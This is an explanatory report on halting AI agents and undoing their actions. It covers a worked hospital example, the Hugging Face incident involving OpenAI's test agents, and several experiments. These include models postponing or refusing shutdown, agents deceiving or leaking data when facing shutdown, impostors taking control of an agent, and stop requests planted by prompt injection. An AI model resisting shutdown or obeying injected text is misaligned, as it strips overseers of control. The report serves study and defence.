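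When agents share a helper, a simple cascade also stops work that should continue. If the hospital's pharmacy also uses the delivery agent, cancelling everything below the purchasing agent will stop medicine deliveries too. *VERA* (2026) points out that older systems for revoking certificates cancel a whole credential, whereas here the hospital needs to cancel one relationship between two agents.

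Leaving the shared agent alone is also unsafe, because it could finish the purchasing agent's work under the pharmacy's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore record which authorities are sufficient for each piece of work. If either purchasing or the pharmacy can authorise a delivery, the delivery may continue after purchasing loses its authority, but only once the system has explicitly moved it to the pharmacy's authority. If the delivery needs approval from both, it has to stop.

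### The last path to close

An invented example shows how these delays combine. At 4:00 p.m. on Thursday, the IT department kills the parent agent without knowing about its sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a self-contained token that lasts an hour, and only the parent could renew it. The haulage firm's gateway caches each permission for 30 minutes, even if the token expires in the meantime. The parent has also scheduled a glove order for 7:00 a.m. on Friday, and the scheduler will send it with its own login.

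| What still runs | Why | When it ends by itself | Time after the kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agent | Its token dates from 3:20 p.m. | 4:20 p.m. | 20 minutes |
| Delivery agent, by token | Its token dates from 3:35 p.m. | 4:35 p.m. | 35 minutes |
| Ordering agent | Its token dates from 3:50 p.m. | 4:50 p.m. | 50 minutes |
| Delivery agent, by cached permission | The gateway may cache it as late as 4:35 p.m. | 5:05 p.m. | 65 minutes |
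| Scheduled glove order | The scheduler has its own login | 7:00 a.m. Friday | 15 hours |

If tᵢ is the time that path i takes to close, the whole system takes

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Here T is 15 hours. T covers only the propagation delay, so the time needed to detect the problem and decide to act is additional. If the glove order repeated every week, T would have no limit.

The formula also shows which repairs are worth making first. Replacing the one-hour tokens with five-minute ones would take a lot of work and leave T at 15 hours. Deleting the scheduled order would cut T to 65 minutes. Five-minute tokens would then cut it to at most 35 minutes, because the gateway could not cache a permission after 4:05 p.m. If the haulage firm also stopped caching permissions, T would be at most five minutes. Orders that the supplier had already accepted would still need compensation.

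### A safe order of shutdown

Closing every path at once would be fast, but it could damage records that other people and programs rely on. Suppose the ordering agent is moving 40 boxes of gloves from the central store to a ward. It subtracts 40 from the store's total, then adds 40 to the ward's. If somebody kills it between the two steps, 40 boxes will be missing from the records, and another buyer may reorder them.

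A database can prevent this by treating both changes as one transaction, which either succeeds completely or has no effect. But the hospital and its supplier have separate databases, and usually no single transaction covers both. If the program stops after the supplier accepts an order but before the hospital records it, the hospital will not know that the gloves are coming. The program may also leave a record locked, so nobody else can correct it.

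Chemical plants pose a more dangerous version of this problem. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the very release that the operators are trying to prevent. They therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown for agents under test, in which a controller uses protected records of everything that each agent has started. Adapted to the hospital, and with a step added for unfinished changes, the order could be:

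1. Bar the parent and its sub-agents from delegating, scheduling or obtaining new credentials.
2. List their running tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials, using records that the agents cannot alter.
3. Disable anything that would restart them or react to their silence, including saved instructions.
4. Have a human buyer or a trusted program take over any work that must continue.
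5. Give each unfinished change to shared data a short deadline to finish or reverse.
6. Cancel the remaining tasks, revoke the credentials and ask outside services to refuse any that still work.
7. End the agents' processes.
8. Have a separate program check for surviving processes, pending tasks and working credentials.

Revoking credentials comes late in the list because the agents may need them to finish or reverse a change. If the agents are doing serious harm, the hospital should revoke access immediately and repair the records afterwards, for which staff will need their own credentials. Lu likewise says verification should follow an emergency stop and not delay it.

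The sixth step requires help from other companies. Zhu and Wang ran a small set of tests in which an agent had scheduled an action before the shutdown. The action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped issuing new authority. It failed in both runs where the receiving service also refused the old authority. These tests involved no real outside company, and a supplier may not offer such a control.

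The final check can also miss an order in transit. The hospital might find its outgoing queue empty just before a program sends the order, and the supplier might find its incoming queue empty just before it arrives. Both reports would be true. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by matching every message sent with a record of what became of it. If a record is missing, their method reports the result as indeterminate, however long the operator has waited.

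### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face is the clearest known case in which control over stopping AI agents was split between organizations. Hugging Face could see the agents' activity on its systems but didn't know who was running them, and OpenAI, which was running them, didn't know that they had reached Hugging Face.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first detected the activity through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked credentials. They used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. Commercial AI services had refused to process the logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the team ran a model on its own machines.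 When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it still did not know which model powered the agents.

OpenAI's technical report gives the other side of the response:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 5 | OpenAI took an affected internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
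| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents were active on Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the incident |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents and stopped the tests |
| July 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the main model's family |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down another model from that family |

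OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents' operator nine days after the main activity at Hugging Face began and four days after the public disclosure. They made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

OpenAI credits Hugging Face's team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But this could not end the agents' processes, which ran at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons its investigators could not determine. Some of the activity may therefore have ended without anyone deciding to stop it.

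OpenAI had both the alert and the means to halt the test on June 27, so not halting it was a failure of judgement. In August, OpenAI adopted a rule that gives staff 30 minutes to clear an alert. Under that rule, staff would probably have had to pause the June test.

The number of agents made containment harder. METR found that the test launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Suppose responders try to stop those 700 individually and have a 99% chance of finding each one. They will miss seven on average, and the chance that they miss none is

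0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

That is less than one in 1,000. Stopping the entire test is much more reliable, although it also halts thousands of agents that weren't involved. This does little harm in a laboratory test, but a company whose customers depended on those agents would have a harder choice.

### Identifying agents and keeping track of them

Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI sooner if the agents' requests had identified their operator. Alan Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, linked to information that others could look up. One aim is to help people find whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) places identifiers within a wider set of shared systems for tracing agents' actions to those responsible and for detecting and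 repairing harm.

With such identifiers, the haulage firm could see that a booking came from the hospital's delivery agent, which other agent had started that agent, and whom to call. The firm could block the delivery agent and still take bookings from the hospital's human staff. The identifier would need a digital signature, or anyone could copy it. It would also be of little use if an agent left it out or used somebody else's login. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents.

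An identifier helps outsiders, but the hospital, as the operator, also needs an inventory of each agent's owner, parent, credentials, scheduled jobs and the machines it runs on. In the worked example, the hospital could have used this inventory to find Friday's order on Thursday afternoon. Keeping the inventory complete can be hard. On July 29, OpenAI discovered another model running, six days after it had reported the family shut down. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations use agents they never approved. An inventory based on approvals would miss some of these, so the hospital would also need to search its network traffic and login records.

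The operator has to decide how much of an agent's identity to remove. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. After revocation alone, other services may still trust the agent's registration, so someone could later reuse it. The hospital might revoke access while it investigates and deprovision the agent only if it decides to replace it. In either case, it should keep the agent's logs to trace any remaining work.

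### Whether a universal switch could work

A single switch for all AI agents would avoid the need to trace each one, but Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that helps businesses monitor agents, calls it "near impossible to implement today" in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. He compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Agents run on many companies' models and machines, and some use downloaded model weights. A switch that stopped them all would also stop services that people depend on, and would be an obvious target for attackers.

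Rebholz recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. Other security executives in the same article suggest dividing agents into small groups, giving each agent a separate identity from the person who launched it, and issuing credentials that expire. Their companies sell security products or services, but the advice fits the evidence. Small groups make a stop more selective, separate identities let a service block an agent without blocking its owner, and expiring credentials limit how long a forgotten agent can work.

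Local controls can narrow the gap considerably if organisations share enough information to use them together. With a shared identifier, the hospital could halt the parent agent, the cloud company could halt the sub-agents, and the supplier could halt any orders still in its queue. If an agent ran on a stranger's computer with downloaded weights and no identifier, other organisations could refuse its requests, as Hugging Face did, but only the people in control of that computer could end its process.

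## Whether agents halt when they are told to

A request to stop, such as a notice on the supplier's website or an instruction from the hospital, works only if the agent reads and obeys it. Recent experiments have measured how often agents do.

### KILLBENCH and messages from outsiders

Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH, a set of 800 tasks for agents that use websites. In 550 of them, the user wants something harmful, such as collecting people's contact details, spreading misinformation or scanning a site for weaknesses. The other 250 are benign. The agents worked on imitation websites in a closed test environment, and the team put a stop signal on the second page each agent opened.

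The team tested four agent configurations:

- The default agent reads the text of each page.
- The multimodal agent also sees the page as an image.
- The forewarned agent has instructions from its operator to ignore any stop signal on a page.
- The uncensored agent runs on an open model from which somebody has removed the safety training.

The team ran the first three agents on four models and the uncensored agent on a fifth, for a total of 13 combinations. It tried four signals on each combination: a direct command, a legal notice barring automated visitors, a string of characters optimised on a small model, and AutoGuard, a text that an automated search had selected because it halted many models.

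A signal can fail in delivery, if the agent never reads it, or in compliance, if the agent reads it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only compliance. Some agents also refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, so Lee and colleagues leave those cases out and report a conditional halt rate:

H / (1 − R)

With AutoGuard, the default agent running GPT-5.2 refused 24.2% of all harmful tasks before reading the signal and halted as soon as it read the signal in another 62.8%. Its conditional halt rate, the share of the remaining 75.8% of tasks in which it halted at the signal, was therefore 62.8/75.8, or 83%. Halting only after doing part of the harmful task did not count.

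| Model | Default | Multimodal | Forewarned | Uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 91% | 19% | – |
| Grok-4.3 | 74% | 98% | 32% | – |
| Qwen3.6 | 48% | 65% | 13% | – |
| Gemma 4 | 22% | 26% | 1% | – |
| Qwen3.5, safety training removed | – | – | – | 39% |

Averaged over all 13 combinations, AutoGuard halted 47% of the agents that read it. The equivalent rate was 46% for the direct command, 23% for the legal notice and 4% for the optimised string. The team ran each combination only once, so the one-point gap between AutoGuard and the direct command is no reason to prefer either.

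Every model halted less often when told in advance to ignore the stop signal. The signal is most needed against operators who deliberately send agents to do harm, but it is also least reliable against them because they can easily add such instructions.

The uncensored agent halted more often than the default agent running Gemma 4, which still had its safety training, but it almost never complied with the legal notice (0.2%). Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the safety training removed the model's tendency to defer to the law but not its tendency to follow text that looks like a developer's instructions.

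Some of the halts may not be due to the signal, since GPT-5.2 halted on 62% of the harmful tasks without one. The team therefore checked whether each agent's written reasoning cited the signal as the reason for halting. For GPT-5.2 with AutoGuard, the reasoning cited the signal in 90% of the default agent's halts but only 20% of the forewarned agent's. Most of the halts in the forewarned agent's 19% may therefore be refusals it would have made anyway.

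#### Why the rates are upper bounds

On the open web, a signal has to be both delivered and obeyed:

P(halt) = P(agent reads the signal) × P(agent halts, having read it)

KILLBENCH sets the probability that an agent reads the halt signal at 1 for every agent that has not already refused. A real agent might never open the page with the signal, or the program that runs the agent might cut the text to save space. AutoGuard puts its text in a part of the page that human visitors do not see, so an agent that works only from screenshots would miss it. If half of all agents read the signal and 83% of those halted, the overall rate would be about 42%.

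The second term could also fall over time. Attackers use prompt injection, which means planting text that redirects an agent, to make agents leak private data. A website's stop signal relies on the same weakness, agents' tendency to follow commands they read on web pages. Developers who train their models to ignore these commands will protect users from attackers but make the models harder for website owners to halt.

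A halt rate does not measure how much harm was prevented. Lee and colleagues did not score whether the agents that continued succeeded in their harmful tasks, because the signal might have confused an agent without halting it.

#### The benign tasks lost

The team also ran the 250 benign tasks with each signal, using only GPT-5.2. Without a signal, the agent completed 78.7% of them.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted | Benign tasks completed | Benign tasks lost |
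|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% | about 195 |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% | about 142 |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% | about 193 |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% | about 76 |

The first column averages GPT-5.2's three configurations and includes tasks the model refused before reaching the signal, so its rates are lower than the conditional ones.

None of the signals was good at stopping only the agents doing illegitimate work. The command stopped nearly every agent that read it, whatever its task. AutoGuard did somewhat better, perhaps because the search favoured texts that led a model to judge its task illegitimate, but it still prevented the agent from doing almost three-quarters of its legitimate work.

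On a real site, most agents are probably harmless, so AutoGuard would make more legitimate tasks fail for each harmful agent it halts. Suppose 10,000 agents visit the supplier's site and 100 of them are harmful. At GPT-5.2's rates, AutoGuard would halt 50 of the harmful agents and make about 5,600 legitimate tasks fail, or 112 for each harmful agent halted.

Lee and colleagues suggest placing the signal only on pages where an agent could do serious damage, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. That would spare agents that are only browsing, but not the hospital's agent, which visits the supplier's site to buy things. For the longer term, they propose an authenticated channel through which site operators could tell agents what they may do on a site.

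### Instructions from the agent's own operator

An operator's instruction should stop a model more reliably than a stranger's notice, because the model has a reason to follow it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested this on seven recent models in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to shut down into recordings of agents at work and asked each model for its next response. The recordings came from two standard tests, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working through a command line), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with a coding agent.

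The team planned 63,000 tests, using 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six versions of the request and ten points in each recording. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first have a separate program check the request's digital signature. The team counted postponing, refusing or carrying on working as non-compliance.

Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

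The non-compliance rates leave out empty and garbled replies, in which the model neither stopped nor kept working. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench but registered a stop in only 93.9% of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a non-compliance rate of 8.5% but registered a stop in 71.5% of tests. The share of registered stops is more useful to an operator who needs confirmation that an agent has stopped.

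Even a low failure rate matters when there are many agents. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% failure rate applied to the 700 agents that took part in the activity against Hugging Face, about two would keep working after being told to stop.

#### The reasons that agents gave

In 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious. In another 22%, it put the task first, much as the theory of instrumental goals would predict. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses and said the work was nearly finished in 14%. In a few, they treated a warning about an exhausted budget as a deadline. Kimi K3, for example, once responded to an order to stop by trying to apply its repair faster.

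Models sometimes failed to stop even after a request was confirmed as genuine. In the SWE-chat sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the program had verified the signature. Some non-compliant responses may have been mistakes, because in 18.5% of them the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. A separate AI model sorted the stated reasons, and those reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

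The version of the stop request that agents resisted most varied by source. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen resisted a plain order to stop in 3.5% of tests and a shutdown for an urgent incident in 27.5%. On SWE-chat, it resisted the plain order more often, in 18.2% of tests compared with 5.6% for the incident. On all three sources, agents complied most often when told that someone had cancelled the task, perhaps because this removed the reason to continue.

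### Why experiments give different rates

Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does after it receives a request to halt, so an agent that kept people from sending one would count as fully compliant. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported in September 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown in tests even when told to allow it, a result that Biyani and colleagues cite as complementary evidence. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had asked that July, in a post cited by *Instrumental Choices* (2026), whether such resistance came from self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. Clearer instructions would help only if the cause was ambiguity.

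*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models would misbehave in realistic work tasks when nobody asked them to do anything wrong. The tasks included software tools, a background story and messages between colleagues. The models took a harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, in 15.8% of scenarios where the agent faced being shut down or restricted, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% in those that tempted the agent to take a shortcut. Chen and colleagues think developers may have trained their models more thoroughly on shutdown than on other pressures.

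The 15.8% figure does not measure how often agents refused to stop, because an agent could deceive a colleague and still shut down when told to, or refuse to shut down without deceiving anyone.

| Experiment | Situation | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A website tells an agent on a harmful task to stop | Halting on reading AutoGuard | 1–98% |
| Biyani and colleagues | A signed request tells a coding agent to stop | Postponing, refusing or carrying on | 0–11.7% |
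| Chen and colleagues | An agent doing ordinary work faces shutdown or restriction | Taking a harmful action | 15.8% |

Results also depend on how a team builds its scenarios. Chen and colleagues gave every scenario a safe option and a tempting harmful one, so their rates describe situations with a temptation, not office work in general. They also varied the descriptions given to one model, GPT-4.1, in 400 scenarios. It took a harmful action in 25.75% of them when described as risk-tolerant and 17% when described as risk-averse. The rate was 21.25% when they told it that its actions had real consequences and 18.75% when they called the situation a simulation, a difference of only ten scenarios that could be chance.

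Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was at least 0.95 for the two standard tests and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 average for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the better guide to behaviour in real use, but they cover only 50 coding sessions. The estimates also do not establish whether the tested models themselves recognised the tests.

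Experiments like these can show that a behaviour occurs and which conditions make it more common. To estimate how often it occurs in use, an operator also needs to know how often those conditions arise. Suppose a company runs Qwen on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, where it resisted 2.3% of cancellations and 27.5% of incident shutdowns. If nine in ten of the company's stops are cancellations and the rest are incident shutdowns, it should expect Qwen to resist about 5% of them. If the proportions are reversed, it should expect about 25%. None of these experiments measured how often operators stop agents for each reason.

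### Stops from people not entitled to give them

An agent that obeys every request to stop gives control of its work to anyone who can reach it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts, chat access and stored files.

One researcher posed as an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name. In a conversation where the agent was already suspicious, it noticed that the account was different and refused. In a new private conversation, it had no record of the earlier attempt, accepted the name and began preparing to shut down. It also let the impostor delete its stored memory and take administrative control of it.

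On another occasion, pressure worked without a false identity. An agent had published researchers' names without permission, and one of those researchers rejected each remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server. It then refused to help uninvolved users until its owner told it to stay. The agent also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no mechanism for blocking messages or ending its own process.

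These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt.

Biyani and colleagues tested unauthorised stops more systematically by hiding a shutdown request in files and database results that an agent read during its work. Obeying the request counted as a failure. The table compares how the same models responded to these requests and to genuine ones on Terminal-Bench.

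| Model | Resisted a genuine request, signature check available | Resisted a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
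| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check who had sent a request to halt, most of those that readily obeyed genuine requests also obeyed many planted ones. Fable 5 and Qwen resisted nearly all the planted requests but also many genuine ones. Only DeepSeek did fairly well at both obeying genuine requests and resisting planted ones, and 32 trials are too few to measure its error rate precisely.

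A digital signature can avoid this trade-off. In these tests, the operator's signature covered the wording of the request, the task and the time, so nobody could reuse a valid request to stop a different task. When Fable 5 could check the signature, its resistance to genuine requests fell from 23% to zero. The signature may not explain the whole drop, because the models also received a reminder about the check and an explanation of which operator to trust.

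An optional signature check on stop requests protects only a model that uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in nearly all of the Terminal-Bench tests but obtained a verified result in just 7% of them, so it mostly stopped without confirming who had sent the request. The orchestrating program should therefore check the signature before it passes a request to the model.

Authentication can also keep out people who have good reason to intervene. Perez describes the opposite choice for escalators, where anyone may press the stop button. This allows a fast response, but people can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders. For the hospital's agent, a needless pause does little harm if a human buyer can take over. The hospital could therefore let any logged-in staff member pause the agent, while ignoring requests to stop that arrive in a supplier's web page or email.

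### Combining an instruction with an outside stop

If ordinary software can verify that a stop order is genuine, it can also carry out the order. The hospital's orchestrating program could check a storekeeper's login and block the ordering tool without any input from the model, much as an inference engine can withhold output for a terminated job. The work would then end even if the model did not comply, though perhaps less tidily.

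Instructing an agent to stop is still useful because it lets the agent tidy up first. The agent may be the only source of information about an order it has half-finished or a file it has left unusable, and a sudden block gives it no chance to report these problems. Asking it to finish one named step and report what remains might also prevent some of the resistance from agents that consider their work nearly complete, although the experiments did not test this.

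The operator should not take the agent's reply as confirmation that it has stopped. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, an agent's decision to stop was only text, and something else would have had to end the process. In the tests without a signature check, the agent simply continued its task in 77% of the non-compliant responses, without registering a refusal or a delay. The orchestrating program therefore has to watch for further actions and enforce the deadline itself.

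The supplier can't install such a program on the hospital's server, but it can have its own server reject the agent's orders, which works whether or not the agent reads or obeys a notice. The supplier could also send a notice explaining the rejection, so that a well-behaved agent reports the problem to the hospital instead of retrying.

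## How far an agent's actions can be undone

After halting its agent, the hospital still had to compensate for the three glove orders. How much an operator can recover this way depends on what the agent did, the order in which it acted, and what records the operator kept.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides what an agent changes into its own state and the state of the outside world. The agent's own state consists of its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. All of this is data, so an operator with a saved copy can always restore it. The state of the outside world includes bank balances, deliveries and other people's inboxes, which an operator can often restore only in part.

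The operator controls the files on the agent's own machine, and can restore them if the system has kept a record of the agent's changes. *L3M* (2026) describes a design for an orchestrating program that keeps a journal of the files an agent changes and can restore them when it rewinds the agent. The program cannot undo a web request that the agent has already sent. Rewinding adds a marker to the agent's log without erasing anything from it, so the operator can still see what the agent did before the rewind.

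Restoring only the agent's own state often fails to fix the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 runs, returning the agents to the point just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

Half of the faults appeared within the first 18% of the run, usually long before any visible symptom. An operator who notices a symptom and restores the latest checkpoint will therefore often restore the fault too. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

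### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file, searching a catalogue |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, switching on a setting |
| Compensable | A new action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Booking a ticket, sending an email |
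| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or none at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of a record |

Once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no planning method can remove the need to compensate for it. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. To make mistakes easier to undo, the operator has to change the tools or the order in which the agent uses them.

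An action's class can change over time. The hospital's three glove orders were the same kind of action, but the supplier could still amend the one it had not packed, while the hospital had to pay a restocking fee to return the one already delivered.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a measure of how recoverable a task is:

ρ = (tools whose actions have no effect or are reversible) / (all tools available)

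The hospital's first agent had a stock lookup, a catalogue search and an order form, so its ρ was 2/3. The measure is easy to calculate before the agent starts, but it gives every tool the same weight. An agent with 99 lookup tools and one that can erase patient records would score 0.99.

The paper's rule for how far to go back is more useful. Suppose an agent has taken 12 steps when the user changes the request, and step 5 is the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent should return to the end of step 4, because stopping any later would leave the conflict in place and going back further would discard good work.

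In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, agents that followed this rule produced results about as good as those of agents that started over, while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

### Sagas

In the 1980s, database engineers faced a similar problem with long all-or-nothing transactions, which tied up resources that shorter ones needed. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones so that other transactions could run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed.

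Each step T therefore needs a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the sequence is

T₁, T₂, T₃, (T₄ fails), C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensating steps run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a shop should refund a payment before it closes the order that the payment refers to.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to groups of agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, and then plans again. It stores each booking's reference, cancellation terms and dependencies outside the model's context, because a model may lose track of such details in a long conversation.

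Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone on four planning problems. In one problem, a family preparing a 6:00 p.m. dinner learns that a relative's flight will land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended and moved the dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM avoids such errors by storing the constraints separately and having small agents check each new plan against them.

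Four problems are too few to estimate a success rate. They also test whether a plan is consistent, which is easier than getting a real hotel to cancel a booking.

A saga gives a weaker guarantee than a single transaction. Other people can see and act on the intermediate states, and a compensating step can fail too. If a hotel refuses to cancel a booking, someone has to decide whether to keep trying, accept the loss or ask a person to negotiate.

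### Choosing the order of steps

In an invented example, a glove supplier uses an agent to handle orders from small clinics. For each order, the agent reserves stock, charges the clinic's card, emails a confirmation and deletes the clinic's quotation, which staff had negotiated by hand.

| Step | Class | Remedy | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stock | Reversible | Release the stock | $0 |
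| Charge the card | Compensable | Refund the clinic, but lose the card fee | $3 |
| Email the clinic | Compensable | Send a correction | $2 |
| Delete the quotation | Irreversible without a backup | None; staff have to negotiate again | $60 |

Suppose that banks decline 3% of the charges and that 5% of the orders are for gloves that turn out to be out of stock. If the agent works through the table from bottom to top, a declined card costs the supplier $62, because the agent has already deleted the quotation and sent the email. Missing stock costs $65, because the agent has charged the card as well. The average loss per order is

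0.03 × $62 + 0.97 × 0.05 × $65 ≈ $5

That comes to about $5,000 for every 1,000 orders. If the agent works from top to bottom, the same failures cost nothing. The agent has nothing to undo if the stock is missing, and only has to release the stock if the bank declines the card. Steps that are likely to fail should therefore come early, and steps that are hard to undo should come late.

Reordering doesn't help when somebody finds the mistake after the last step. Suppose the agent misreads 10 of every 1,000 orders and completes them anyway. The supplier could reduce the loss by archiving each quotation for a day before deleting it, or by having a person approve each deletion. The table assumes that staff notice nine of the ten mistakes within a day, that a reviewer catches eight, and that each review costs 50 cents.

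| Design | Calculation | Loss per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 × $65 | $650 |
| Archive for a day, then delete | 9 × $5 + 1 × $65 | $110 |
| Have a person approve each deletion | 8 × $5 + 2 × $65 + 1,000 × $0.50 | $670 |

Approval costs slightly more than it saves here, because the reviewer has to check 990 correct orders to catch eight mistakes. If each quotation were worth $600, approval would reduce the loss from $6,050 to $1,750. Archiving would reduce it further, to $650, but an agent can't archive a payment or an email to a stranger. Approval is most useful for costly actions that the operator cannot delay or make reversible.

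#### Checking for a way back before acting

Software can do part of the reviewer's job. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tools could reverse or offset it and how much would be lost. The program then works backwards through the proposed actions, looking for an inverse of each. It gives every undo step u a score φ between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the result:

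score = min φ(u)

The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80, including all irreversible actions, which score zero. If the person who wrote the rules is fully confident in them, a refund that loses a tenth of the value scores 0.9 and is allowed, while one that loses three-tenths scores 0.7 and is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested the POLAR check with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, with and without the check. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. With the check, the small model Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's scores fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks.

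Kang and colleagues point out that the task score does not measure prevented harm. If a check refused every action, it would prevent all irreversible mistakes, but the agent would complete no work. The results therefore cannot be used to judge whether the prevented harm justified the lost tasks. Refusal is also only one response to a risky action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists others, including changing the action's details, deferring it until a condition is met and passing it to a person. POLAR has a mode that asks the user to confirm, but Kang and colleagues give comparative results only for refusals.

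### Rewinding and trying again

Some prototypes let an agent return to an earlier state after a mistake and take a different route. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The orchestrating program restores the files and the context, then adds the note.

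On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 completed 87.8%, compared with 62.2% when the agent carried on after an error. In a separate test, the team continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point, once with rewinding and once without. Rewinding succeeded in 30% of them, compared with 8% for carrying on. On an existing test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

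Removing one part of the system at a time showed that the parts depend on each other:

| Version of AgentRewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding an agent's context but not its files led to worse results than not rewinding. The agent's record of the work no longer matched the files. The low score without the note fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a restored agent often repeats a bad plan.

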